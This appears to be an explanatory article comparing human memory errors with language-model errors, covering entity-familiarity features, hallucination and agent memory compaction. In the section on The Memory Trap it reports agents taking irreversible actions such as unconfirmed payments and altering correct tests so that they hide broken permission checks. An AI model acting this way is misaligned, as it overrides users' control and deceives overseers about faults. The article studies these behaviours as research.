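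A second study by Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. Models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 answers, and models trained on neutral text did so in 1. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183; others gave 133, 18 or 13.

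Tian and Rizoiu compare this to fuzzy-trace theory, in which people remember the gist of an event longer than its exact details. After further training, the models trained on the false posts gave 183 in only 3 replies, down from 22 of 48, but their answers were still usually far too high. Part of this error did not come from the posts, because models trained on neutral text also often gave 133.

The wording of the posts mattered more than the count they gave. When the researchers wrote new passages that gave the correct count of 24 but described "arrests for arson", the models claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 58% of their answers. When the passages said 183 but described the charges accurately, the models never made that claim. One model that had read the misleading wording wrote that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson". Checking only the number would have missed this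 error.

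## Recognising a name without recalling the facts

Misleading questions and false childhood stories cause memory errors by giving people wrong information, but psychologists have also produced a memory error without doing so. People who read a list of ordinary names aloud mistook some of them for the names of celebrities the next day, because the names seemed familiar and they had forgotten why. Language models also have internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and some of their invented answers seem to begin when a name is familiar but the facts are missing.

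### Sebastian Weisdorf

In 1989 the psychologists Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko had people read aloud a list of names such as Sebastian Weisdorf, supposedly to study pronunciation. Either immediately or a day later, the same people judged which names on a longer list belonged to famous people. The longer list mixed names they had read with new nonfamous names and the names of mildly famous people. The experimenters told everyone that none of the names read aloud was famous, so anyone who remembered reading a name could rule it out.

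*Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* (Bjork and Bjork, 2003) reports that people tested straight after reading nonfamous names called 12% of them famous, compared with 21% of new nonfamous names. Among people tested a day later, the figures were 16% and 8%. The rate for names they had read was only slightly higher, but these people said "famous" less readily in general, and they were twice as likely to say it of a name they had read as of a new one.

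A companion study, *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), produced the same reversal without a delay. Some students had to listen for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits, either while they read the names or while they judged them.

| Nonfamous names judged famous | Read earlier | New |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at once (original study) | 12% | 21% |
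| Tested a day later (original study) | 16% | 8% |
| Undistracted while reading | 19% | 31% |
| Distracted while reading | 27% | 17% |
| Undistracted while judging | 13% | 18% |
| Distracted while judging | 28% | 14% |

The usual explanation relies on the difference between familiarity and recollection. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, retells George Mandler's example of seeing your butcher on a bus. You are sure you know the man (familiarity), but you cannot say from where until you search your memory and retrieve the shop (recollection). Recollection is slower than familiarity and takes more attention. A student who recollects seeing Sebastian Weisdorf on the reading list immediately judges that the name is not famous, but one who only finds it familiar has to explain the familiarity somehow, and fame is a reasonable guess.

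If this is right, distraction should weaken recollection but not familiarity. Jacoby and colleagues tested this with 64 students, who read a list of names. Half the names were famous, so remembering that a name was on the list gave no clue to its fame. Distracted students later recognised 43% of the names they had read and wrongly recognised 13% of new ones, compared with 65% and 4% for the other students. Yet reading a nonfamous name once made both groups more likely to call it famous, by similar amounts (11 and 12 percentage points). Balota notes that Jacoby's later attempts to measure the two processes separately needed strong assumptions, which psychologists still dispute, but this comparison does not depend on them.

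More recent experiments weaken recollection by changing what people are thinking about. In Buchli (2026), *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility*, 138 students learned 24 nonfamous names and then spent 90 seconds reading a textbook aloud, drawing their own home or drawing their parents' home. After learning a second list, of famous names, they judged 22%, 42% and 51% of the old nonfamous names to be famous, respectively. Every group judged 18% or 19% of new names to be famous. Buchli also reports that the error grew with the distance to the imagined place, but that correlation pools two groups that differed in both task and distance, so it adds little evidence. Some of the errors may instead have come from students who remembered seeing a name but thought it was on the list of famous names.

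In the original 1989 work, people made the error much less often when they were asked where they knew a name from. The information was often still available to them, but they had judged by familiarity without looking for it, as the source monitoring framework would predict.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for something like familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about some 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, a method that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, and scored each feature by

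$$s = \min_t \left( f_t^{\text{known}} - f_t^{\text{unknown}} \right),$$

where $f_t$ is the share of known or unknown names of type $t$ on which the feature is active. Taking the minimum favours features that work for every type of name. The best "known" feature was active on *Michael Jordan* and *Yellow Submarine*, and the best "unknown" feature on *Michael Joordan* and *Turquoise Submarine*.

To see whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a feature's pattern to its internal activity while it runs. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each type. Without steering, it sometimes declined to answer. Adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and preventing the model from producing that pattern greatly reduced them. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though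 it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for the "unknown" feature, but adding its "known" feature did not reduce refusals.

Besides influencing whether the model tried to answer, the features affected its recall of facts. Later parts of the network retrieve facts about a name by attending to it. Adding the "unknown" feature made them attend to the name less, even when it was famous, and adding the "known" feature made them attend to it more.

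Ferrando and colleagues measure the features at the last token of the name. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "When was the player LeBron James born?" it has not yet reached "born" at that point. The features there can reflect how much the model has stored about LeBron James, but not whether it has stored his date of birth.

It could also reflect something simpler. After "LeBron", the word "James" is easy to predict, and the "known" feature might just mark predictable words. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity on web text with the probability that the model had given each token, found correlations of at most 0.067, and concluded that predictability could not explain the features. But such a rare feature cannot correlate strongly with anything. For a signal that is simply on or off, and on for a share $p$ of tokens, the correlation is

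$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\frac{\Delta}{\sigma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in average predictability between the tokens where it is on and the rest, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B is on for 0.6% of tokens, so even a difference of one standard deviation would give a correlation of only 0.08. The measured 0.067 implies a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. Predictability may therefore be part of what this feature marks. That would not make it useless as a sign of familiarity, since a model predicts a name well largely because it has often met it.

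### When declining is the default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answers a question about a person. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball", because training on text rewards a plausible guess. When asked as a chatbot which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced how features inside the model influenced one another to find what caused the difference.

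"Can't answer" features were active by default whenever a user asked the model a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. Nothing suppressed them when the question was about Michael Batkin, so the model declined to answer. For Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated others that represent known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

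This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the features that lead the model to decline. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

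The researchers studied a handful of questions and had to change the features by much more than their ordinary activity, so they think they found only part of the mechanism. Its details also differ between models. Turning up the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer questions about a famous player, but turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline to answer questions about Jordan.

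A newer test needed smaller changes. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, took the average difference in Gemma-4-12B's activity between famous Polish athletes and a mixture of obscure and invented ones, with 42 names of each kind. Adding or subtracting this one pattern had large effects:

| Gemma-4-12B | Declined, unchanged | Declined, after steering |
|---|---|---|
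| Famous athletes, steered towards "unfamiliar" | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure and invented athletes, steered towards "familiar" | 73% | 0% |

When steered towards "familiar", the model fluently invented biographies for people it had previously declined to describe. The added patterns were about 39% and 13% as large as the activity they changed, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had used patterns about twice as large as the activity. Random patterns of the same size only garbled the text. But Brzezinka added the pattern at every token, including the answer's tokens, and found and tested it on the same athletes. The experiment shows that the pattern can control refusals, but not that it normally determines whether the model refuses.

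### Familiar, popular or known?

A model's internal activity can signal that a name is familiar even when the model cannot answer questions about the person, which suggests that the signal does not measure knowledge of the facts. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model. At every size, a classifier trained on the internal activity before the answer ranked a famous name above an invented one 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard that forgave omissions and truncated answers, the counts rose to 6 and 33. The models often identified the person correctly but added a false achievement, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

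So the signal does little to predict whether a particular answer will be true. It is less clear whether it measures popularity. In the later study, Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish names, sorted by how often people visited their Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. In models trained specially on Polish text, the signal rose with popularity, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models the correlation was at most 0.11, although their signals still separated real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. This suggests that the signal depends on how much text about a name the model has seen, which page visits measure only roughly.

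The signal is not a pure measure of exposure either. A classifier given only the letters of a name ranked a real name above an invented one up to 79% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% for classifiers using the activity of the largest model in each family. But the signal carries some information about knowledge, because it helped to predict wrong answers in two models even after Brzezinka allowed for popularity.

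Ferrando and colleagues tested models on 283 songs released after their training data ended, which should be unfamiliar to them. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the "known" feature on 6% to 22%. This is the expected pattern, but the "unknown" feature was inactive on many of the new songs, perhaps because song titles often consist of ordinary phrases.

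A familiar name can also lead a model to a wrong fact it has stored. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post extending part of Ferrando and colleagues' work, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and steering works on this false belief as it does on true ones.

Such errors are hard to spot from a model's internal representations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts wrong answers into two kinds. In the first, the model represents the subject about as strongly as it does in right answers, and in the second, the representation is weaker. The first kind made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, while the second kind fell from 94% to 34%. The most popular subjects therefore produced fewer errors in total, but nearly three in ten of those errors resembled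 real recall internally.

One larger model's behaviour is consistent with a lower threshold for making claims about familiar names. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, produced 47% of the reference facts about the most popular entities and 34% about the least popular, but 62% of its statements about the most popular entities were correct, compared with 69% for the least popular. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures as popularity rose, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changed. The experiment did not examine the models' internal workings, so the cause could be different.

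### A forgotten occasion and a missing fact

People and chatbots both respond to a familiar name as if they knew more about it than they do. This seems to be partly because, in both, recognising a name is separate from recalling facts about it, and recognition can determine the response when the facts are missing. Psychologists inferred this from the effects of distraction and delay, while researchers studying models could change the recognition signal and see the answer change.

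The students and Haiku made different mistakes. The students mistook names that were familiar from the reading list for famous ones, and remembering the list would have corrected them. Haiku was right to treat Karpathy as well known, and it had no forgotten encounter to remember. Its mistake was to answer a question about his papers because it recognised him. A closer human parallel would be someone who recognises the butcher on the bus and, when asked for his name, gives one that sounds likely.

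This account also applies only to models that sometimes decline. Brzezinka found 2 refusals in 2,520 answers from the Bielik models, and none from the largest Qwen3 and PLLuM models, although their activity separated real names from invented ones. These models had no tendency to decline that a familiarity signal could override. Gemma-4 declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which looks more like learned caution about biographies than a measure of what it knew. Models acquire such habits when developers train them to decline.

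A true test of false fame would have to create the familiarity, for example by training a model on attendance lists of invented names, with no facts about anyone. Researchers could then ask the model about those people with nothing else in the prompt. If the "known" features became more active for these names than for invented names it had not seen in training, and the model began to supply biographies, exposure alone would have produced the error. To match the 1989 design, the training texts could also state that nobody on the lists is famous. A model that had learned this could use it to reject the names, as the undistracted students did.

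## Summaries and notes that keep the gist

The people who mistook Sebastian Weisdorf for a celebrity remembered his name but had forgotten the list it came from. Memory for a whole story is uneven too. Frederic Bartlett showed this in his 1932 book with "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One of the young men goes. During the fighting he hears that he has been hit, but he feels no pain and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He returns home, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

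### What Bartlett's readers changed

Bartlett asked readers in Cambridge to write the story from memory about 15 minutes after reading it, and again after days, months or years. Their versions became shorter, and many left out the ghosts. They replaced strange details with familiar ones, so canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and the black thing became foam at the mouth. They also added explanations. After six and a half years, one reader wondered whether the journey had been a pilgrimage, and then became sure of it.

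Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, write that Bartlett mostly reported individual cases and that later attempts to repeat his result had failed. Their own experiment succeeded. Readers forgot more of the story and distorted a larger share of it as the delay grew, and at long delays they added statements of their own.

Repeated recall does not always make memory worse. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger concluded that earlier studies had conflicting results mainly because they left different amounts of time between tests. People who try to recall something again soon afterwards can even remember more. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) reports that Bartlett recorded some impressively accurate recall.

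Bartlett also passed stories along a chain, in which each person read and then reproduced the previous person's version. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared this with having one person recall a story repeatedly, and found that people in a chain forgot more of the original and distorted more in proportion to what they got right. This makes sense because someone recalling a story for the fifth time may still remember the original, while the fifth person in a chain never saw it.

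### How a model loses its past

Afendulev and colleagues had to delete a hybrid model's attention store to make it rely on a compressed trace. Agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools, lose their exact records in ordinary use. A long task can fill even a very large context. As the limit approaches, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary so that the model can continue. Developers call this compaction. The notes that many chat assistants save between conversations have a similar effect.

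Suppose a user tells a travel assistant, "I'm off dairy until the end of March because of some tablets." The assistant writes the note "Avoids dairy". In April the user raves about a fondue, but the storage system does not connect this with the note and leaves it unchanged. In August the assistant books a walking tour, reads the note and tells the hotel that its guest has a dairy allergy. The assistant left out the date and the reason when it wrote the note, the storage system kept the note after it had become false, and the assistant added the allergy when it read the note.

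A user with a lifelong allergy could have produced the same note. *KVMem* (2026) makes this point in general terms. If $C$ is the process that turns a history into a summary, there can be two different histories with

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2),$$

and a model that has only the summary cannot tell which of them happened. Nor will it see that anything is wrong, since errors in a summary are not detectable from the summary alone, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out. The assistant also had to write its note in March, before anyone knew that the reason would matter in August.

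Long tasks require many compactions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), agents such as Codex and Claude Code feed each summary into the next, so information about the original history can only shrink. This is much more like Bartlett's chain of people than like one person recalling a story repeatedly.

The summary can still gain false statements, as the stories did. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts, most of which ask the model for decisions and next steps as well as what has happened. Afterwards, the agent can't distinguish a plan the model made up while summarising from a fact the agent had established. In people, this would be a failure of reality monitoring.

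### Summaries that drop the conditions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense or recommended an action. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B turned this into the claim that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

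Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Depending on the prompt, the count was 76 to 93 for summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 to 87 for DeepSeek. The counts for Claude models did not differ significantly from the count for the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 40. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

These figures overstate how misleading the summaries are. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equalled the number that changed the past tense to the present. Tense therefore seems to be why most summaries were counted as overgeneralised, and few readers would be misled by "surgery is associated with" in place of "surgery was associated with".

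Applying the same measure to people gives a fairer comparison. Experts' summaries of full medical articles, written for other doctors, were not significantly more likely than the articles to state a broad conclusion, while the odds for the models' summaries were 4.85 times the odds for the experts'. (The difference in frequency is less than fivefold. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' would have.) Summaries can therefore be brief and still keep the conditions.

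The problem persists in newer systems. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had one AI agent collect evidence for each conclusion in a research report and another look for evidence that limited it. A third model then judged whether the conclusion was overstated. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some of these errors may not come from compression, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

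Compaction, in which a summary replaces an agent's earlier context, can drop instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild two existing programs under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access and no solution derived from the original. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In summaries of real programming sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

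### Notes that outgrow their occasion

A lost condition does harm only if the agent later acts as though it had never existed. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trap*. Users asked an agent for small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent saved a note. In a new session, the agent was given a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Some agents had no memory of the chore, some had the full transcript and some had their own note. The table shows how often each group took an irreversible step without asking the user, in 100 everyday scenarios.

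| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on a five-level scale. For example, one note turned "Go ahead, no need to check with me" into a standing rule against asking for confirmation.

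Liang and colleagues set out what should follow if the writing were the only problem. Suppose that acting without confirmation is right in one situation, $c_0$, and harmful in all others. An agent that obeyed its notes exactly would never do harm with a note that mentioned $c_0$. With a note that left it out, the agent would do harm at the rate

$$P(x \ne c_0),$$

the probability that a new situation $x$ is a different one.

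For the agents, losing the exact wording was only part of the cause of this kind of error. Sonnet 4.6 still acted unsafely in 34% of cases when it read transcripts that kept the user's exact words and the situation, so it must have drawn too broad a lesson while reading. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow also led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, not much less than the 86% for the broadest.

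A second experiment fits the gist explanation better. Agents first repaired ten software tests that were outdated because the programs had changed on purpose, so updating the tests was right. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that let unknown users delete data. When Sonnet 5 had its own note from the repairs, in 82% of attempts it altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was less than 1% with the transcripts of the repairs and 3% with no memory. Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern (77% with the note, 9% with the transcripts and 12% with no memory), but Sonnet 4.6 also made the error in 45% of attempts with the transcripts. In most of the models, the full record prevented the error, as an intact verbatim trace should in fuzzy-trace theory.

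Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates do not show how often this happens in practice. Five of the six models they tested were Claude models. The sixth, GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes about permissions, but it hid 96% of the faults when it had its notes on test repairs, compared with 36% when it did not.

### Where assistants' memory systems fail

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested separately how well commercial memory systems record, update and use facts about a user. They generated conversations for 20 fictional users, about 1,500 exchanges each, and marked nearly 15,000 facts that a system should record or update. They tested six systems but could not inspect the notes of one.

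At most 62% of a system's notes were accurate. The systems did worse at updating their notes. In the shorter version of the test, they made between 5% and 62% of the required changes and missed nearly all the rest, often because they had never recorded the old fact. They changed a note wrongly at most 1.2% of the time. In Schacter's terms, updating produced far more forgetting than distortion. The systems answered 35% to 67% of the final questions correctly.

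The conversations also contained traps, in which the assistant mentioned something false about the user and the user did not react. Systems stored 19% to 55% of these remarks as facts about the user. This is a source error, and anyone who later sees only the note cannot tell that the user never said it.

MemOS, the best system on most measures, comes from MemTensor, which employs several of the researchers. But it made nearly 72,000 notes when the test required about 15,000, and it was the worst at ignoring the traps. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so a current model might use the same notes better.

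### Making models forget

If losing the exact record produces human-like errors, limiting a model's notes should make its memory more like a person's. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. In the digit-span test, people could repeat 6.9 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory changed most scores very little.

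Wang and colleagues then gave the models four slots for notes, because people are thought to hold about four chunks of information at once. Each model read the material, filled the slots and answered with only the notes in view. Five of the nine models now managed 7 to 9 digits. Claude Opus 4.6 still managed 20, GPT-5.4 and one Qwen model managed 19, and the smallest Llama model managed none.

Similar scores came from different errors. When models that were only told to act forgetful got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right length 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. These models often repeated the whole sequence with one or two digits changed in the middle, which looks more like acting out a mistake than forgetting. The models with four slots tended to cut the sequence short, for example giving 31034 for 31034131. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 94% of the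 time for the four-slot models, 71% for people and 56% for the models told to act forgetful.

The answers were probably short because the instructions told the model to store chunks of one to three items, starting from the beginning, and to accept that the rest would be lost. A model that followed these instructions could keep at most 12 digits, always the first ones, so its forgetting was partly a result of the instructions.

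A string of digits also has no gist. The test closest to Bartlett's asked for recall of a short story, and with four slots GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.94 to 0.66, close to the human score of 0.60. But the score measures how similar the recalled story is in meaning, so a version with boats instead of canoes would lose very little. A closer test would use a newly written story with strange details, since models' training data includes text about "The War of the Ghosts." The model would retell the story several times, each time from notes on its last version, and researchers would count the details it left out, made ordinary or invented.

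### Closer than the other comparisons

Summaries and notes are probably the closest match to gist-based recall in the ordinary use of language models. The exact record is gone, and the model fills in the missing details from what remains and from general knowledge, as Bartlett's readers did. In the test repairs, restoring the record removed most of the error in several models. The comparison doesn't hold when an agent misapplies a full transcript, because nothing has been lost.

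The loss also happens differently. People don't choose what to forget, whereas a model writes its summary deliberately, with access to the whole text, before the software deletes that text. The summary does not fade with age.

People cannot read their own memory traces, but they can check a written summary against the history while the history still exists. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes having a program compare the two and remove statements in the summary that the history does not support. This catches inventions, but it cannot restore a rule that the summary left out.

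Developers can also keep the original. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent with a plausible summary may have no reason to open the file. The scores are also weak evidence of whether the file could have restored the lost rules, because an agent could break the ban on copying and still pass the tests.

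## Which remedies for human memory errors work on models

People often misremember something while still holding the information that would correct them, like Salle and colleagues' agents, which did no better with access to their full history. Most of the remedies that psychologists have tested get people to use what they already remember, or to stay silent when they remember too little, without giving them new information. Some of these remedies also improve language models' answers, though usually for a different reason. Researchers can also do several things to a model that nobody can do to a person.

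### Warnings

Warning people about the illusion of having heard *sleep* weakens it but does not remove it. McDermott and Roediger (1998), in *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories*, put the critical word in only half of their 15-word lists. Informed participants watched for the word and were tested on it alone right after each list. They did better than uninformed people but were still poor at telling which lists had contained it. Gallo and colleagues (1997), in *Remembering Words Not Presented in Lists*, also found that forewarned people accepted fewer lures but still accepted some.

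A warning can make people accept fewer lures without improving their memory. Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004), in *Strategic Processes in False Recognition Memory*, had 40 students judge words at the sound of a tone, which came between 0.2 and 1.1 seconds after each word appeared. The half who had received a warning said "old" less often to lures, but also to studied words and unrelated words, and their d′ for telling studied words from lures was no higher than the other students'. Extra time helped more. Students could hardly tell lures from studied words at the earliest tone, but they improved at later ones. In a second experiment, one group was told to say "old" to the lures on purpose, and they accepted more lures than studied words. So people can pick out the word that fits a list's theme, but seem to lack a memory that would settle whether it was on the list.

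Warnings work better against misleading accounts, such as the one that called a hammer a screwdriver. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined results from 25 papers in which people learned, just before the memory test, that the account contained or might contain errors. They measured the misinformation effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer about details the account left alone divided by the odds for details it misreported. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Warnings reduced the ratio from 3.40 to 1.47. If people got 70% of the untouched details right, they would get 41% of the misreported ones right without a warning and 61% with one. Warnings hardly affected memory for the untouched details.

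On the logarithmic scale that Blank and Launay used for their own analyses, the effect shrank to about 31% of its size. They report 43%, because 1.47 is 43% of 3.40, but that calculation treats a ratio of 0 as no effect, when it should be 1. When the experimenters in three of the papers also explained why they had planted false details, no significant effect remained, though this finding is based on only a dozen results.

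The two kinds of warning probably differ in whether people still have a memory that could correct the error. Many people who report the screwdriver still remember the hammer, but few remember anything that would prove *sleep* was absent.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a warning is a sentence in the system prompt, the instructions it reads before the user's message. Han, Jang and colleagues told six models to answer from their own knowledge if a document appeared to contain incorrect information. On one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted about 44% of the false claims without the warning, and the warning cut this by 69%, to roughly 14%. (The paper reports the drop as 69 percentage points, which is impossible from 44%.) GPT-4o mini went from about 75% to about 60%, and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hardly changed. However, every document in the test was false,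 so a model that ignored all documents would have scored perfectly. Heit and colleagues' students also accepted fewer false items after a warning, but were no better at spotting them.

Feng and colleagues gave models false equations along with mathematics problems, and told them to correct any errors in what the user supplied. Accuracy was still 10 to 56 percentage points lower than without the equations, a relative fall of 10% to 72%. With the instruction, GPT-4o mini tried to correct the equations in 94% of cases instead of 9%, but its accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%. They also tested the instruction on problems without false equations, where it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 98% to 96%. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 41% to 27% with the instruction. It attempted many more corrections, and nearly all of them were wrong.

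Training worked better than instructions. Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on about 1,000 examples whose first reasoning step corrected the user's error. When also given the instruction, the trained model scored 96% whether or not the problem came with false equations. Early correction mattered because later steps build on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues also inserted true corrections into the reasoning of Llama models, and these helped most in the first tenth of the steps.

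A witness who is warned about misleading information must work out which memories came from the slides. A model's context already shows which text the user wrote, so the warning only changes whether the model relies on that text or on its weights. The warning's effect may vary so much between models because it depends on how much priority each one gives a developer's instructions over a user's material. Newer models may respond better to warnings.

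Nobody seems to have tested a warning about *sleep* on models, and a model that can see the list would have little room to improve. A hybrid model limited to its recurrent state would be a better subject. If it behaved like the warned students, it would answer "yes" less often to every kind of word but would be no better at distinguishing lures from listed words.

### Asking for the source

Lindsay and Johnson (1989), in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source*, showed people a picture of an office and then had some of them read a description that mentioned objects not in the picture. When a test asked only whether each object had been in the picture, people who had read the misleading description wrongly said yes more often than people who had not. When the test asked whether they had seen the object, read about it, both or neither, the difference disappeared.

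Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter (2000), in *Escape from illusion*, explain this much as psychologists explain the false fame of Sebastian Weisdorf. People tend to judge by familiarity unless a question about the source makes them look for specific details. The effect also appeared when people were tested three days after seeing pictures of cats, cars and other categories. They mistook fewer new pictures from those categories for old ones when they had to choose between "old and identical", "new but related" and "new and unrelated" instead of between "old" and "new".

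Asking people for the details of a memory helps only if true and false memories differ in their details. In the word-list experiments, people describe their memory of the missing word much as they describe their memories of words that were on the list, with slightly less about how it sounded and how they reacted to it. Dodson and colleagues report that asking for details does little to reduce this error. Even with misleading accounts, the remedy is incomplete. Blank and Launay note that people who take a source test still often claim to have seen a suggested detail, so some experimenters have added a warning to the test.

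For models, one counterpart is a prompt that names a source in advance. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *"According to …"*, added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of each answer consisted of character strings found in Wikipedia. The share rose, and the answers often became more accurate as well. The share fell when the prompt asked the model not to use Wikipedia. They found similar effects with medical abstracts and the US tax code.

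The witness looks for the origin of a memory that has already come to mind, whereas the phrase changes what the model produces. Training has linked such words with the kind of text that follows them, so they make encyclopedic wording more likely. The measure counts only copying, so a sentence copied exactly from the article on one bridge would score perfectly in an answer about another, even if it was false there. An answer that opens with "According to Wikipedia" does not show that the model learned the fact there, since models' reports about their sources are often unreliable.

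When the answer should come from a document in the context, a closer equivalent is to have the model quote the relevant sentence before answering. A program can then check that the sentence appears in the document, which no experimenter can do with a witness's memory.

### Permission not to answer

A person who remembers too little can also decline to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, had people take the same general knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions, and they won money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. They mostly skipped the questions they had been unsure of, which made their remaining answers more accurate, and a heavier penalty for wrong answers increased accuracy further. However,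 they gave fewer right answers in total.

How much people gained from being free to leave questions out depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. This freedom hardly helped on deceptive questions, where many people were confident of a wrong answer.

Chatbots can always say "I don't know", yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday after an instruction to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose that the plausible answers to a question consist of a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid answers, as common as they are in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take the quiz if one counts it as judging an answer valid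 whenever it gives that answer a probability above $1/|E|$. If it misjudges a share $q$ of the items, then the rate at which it produces errors itself is

$$\text{err} \ge 2q - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the threshold and those answers' share of the training data.

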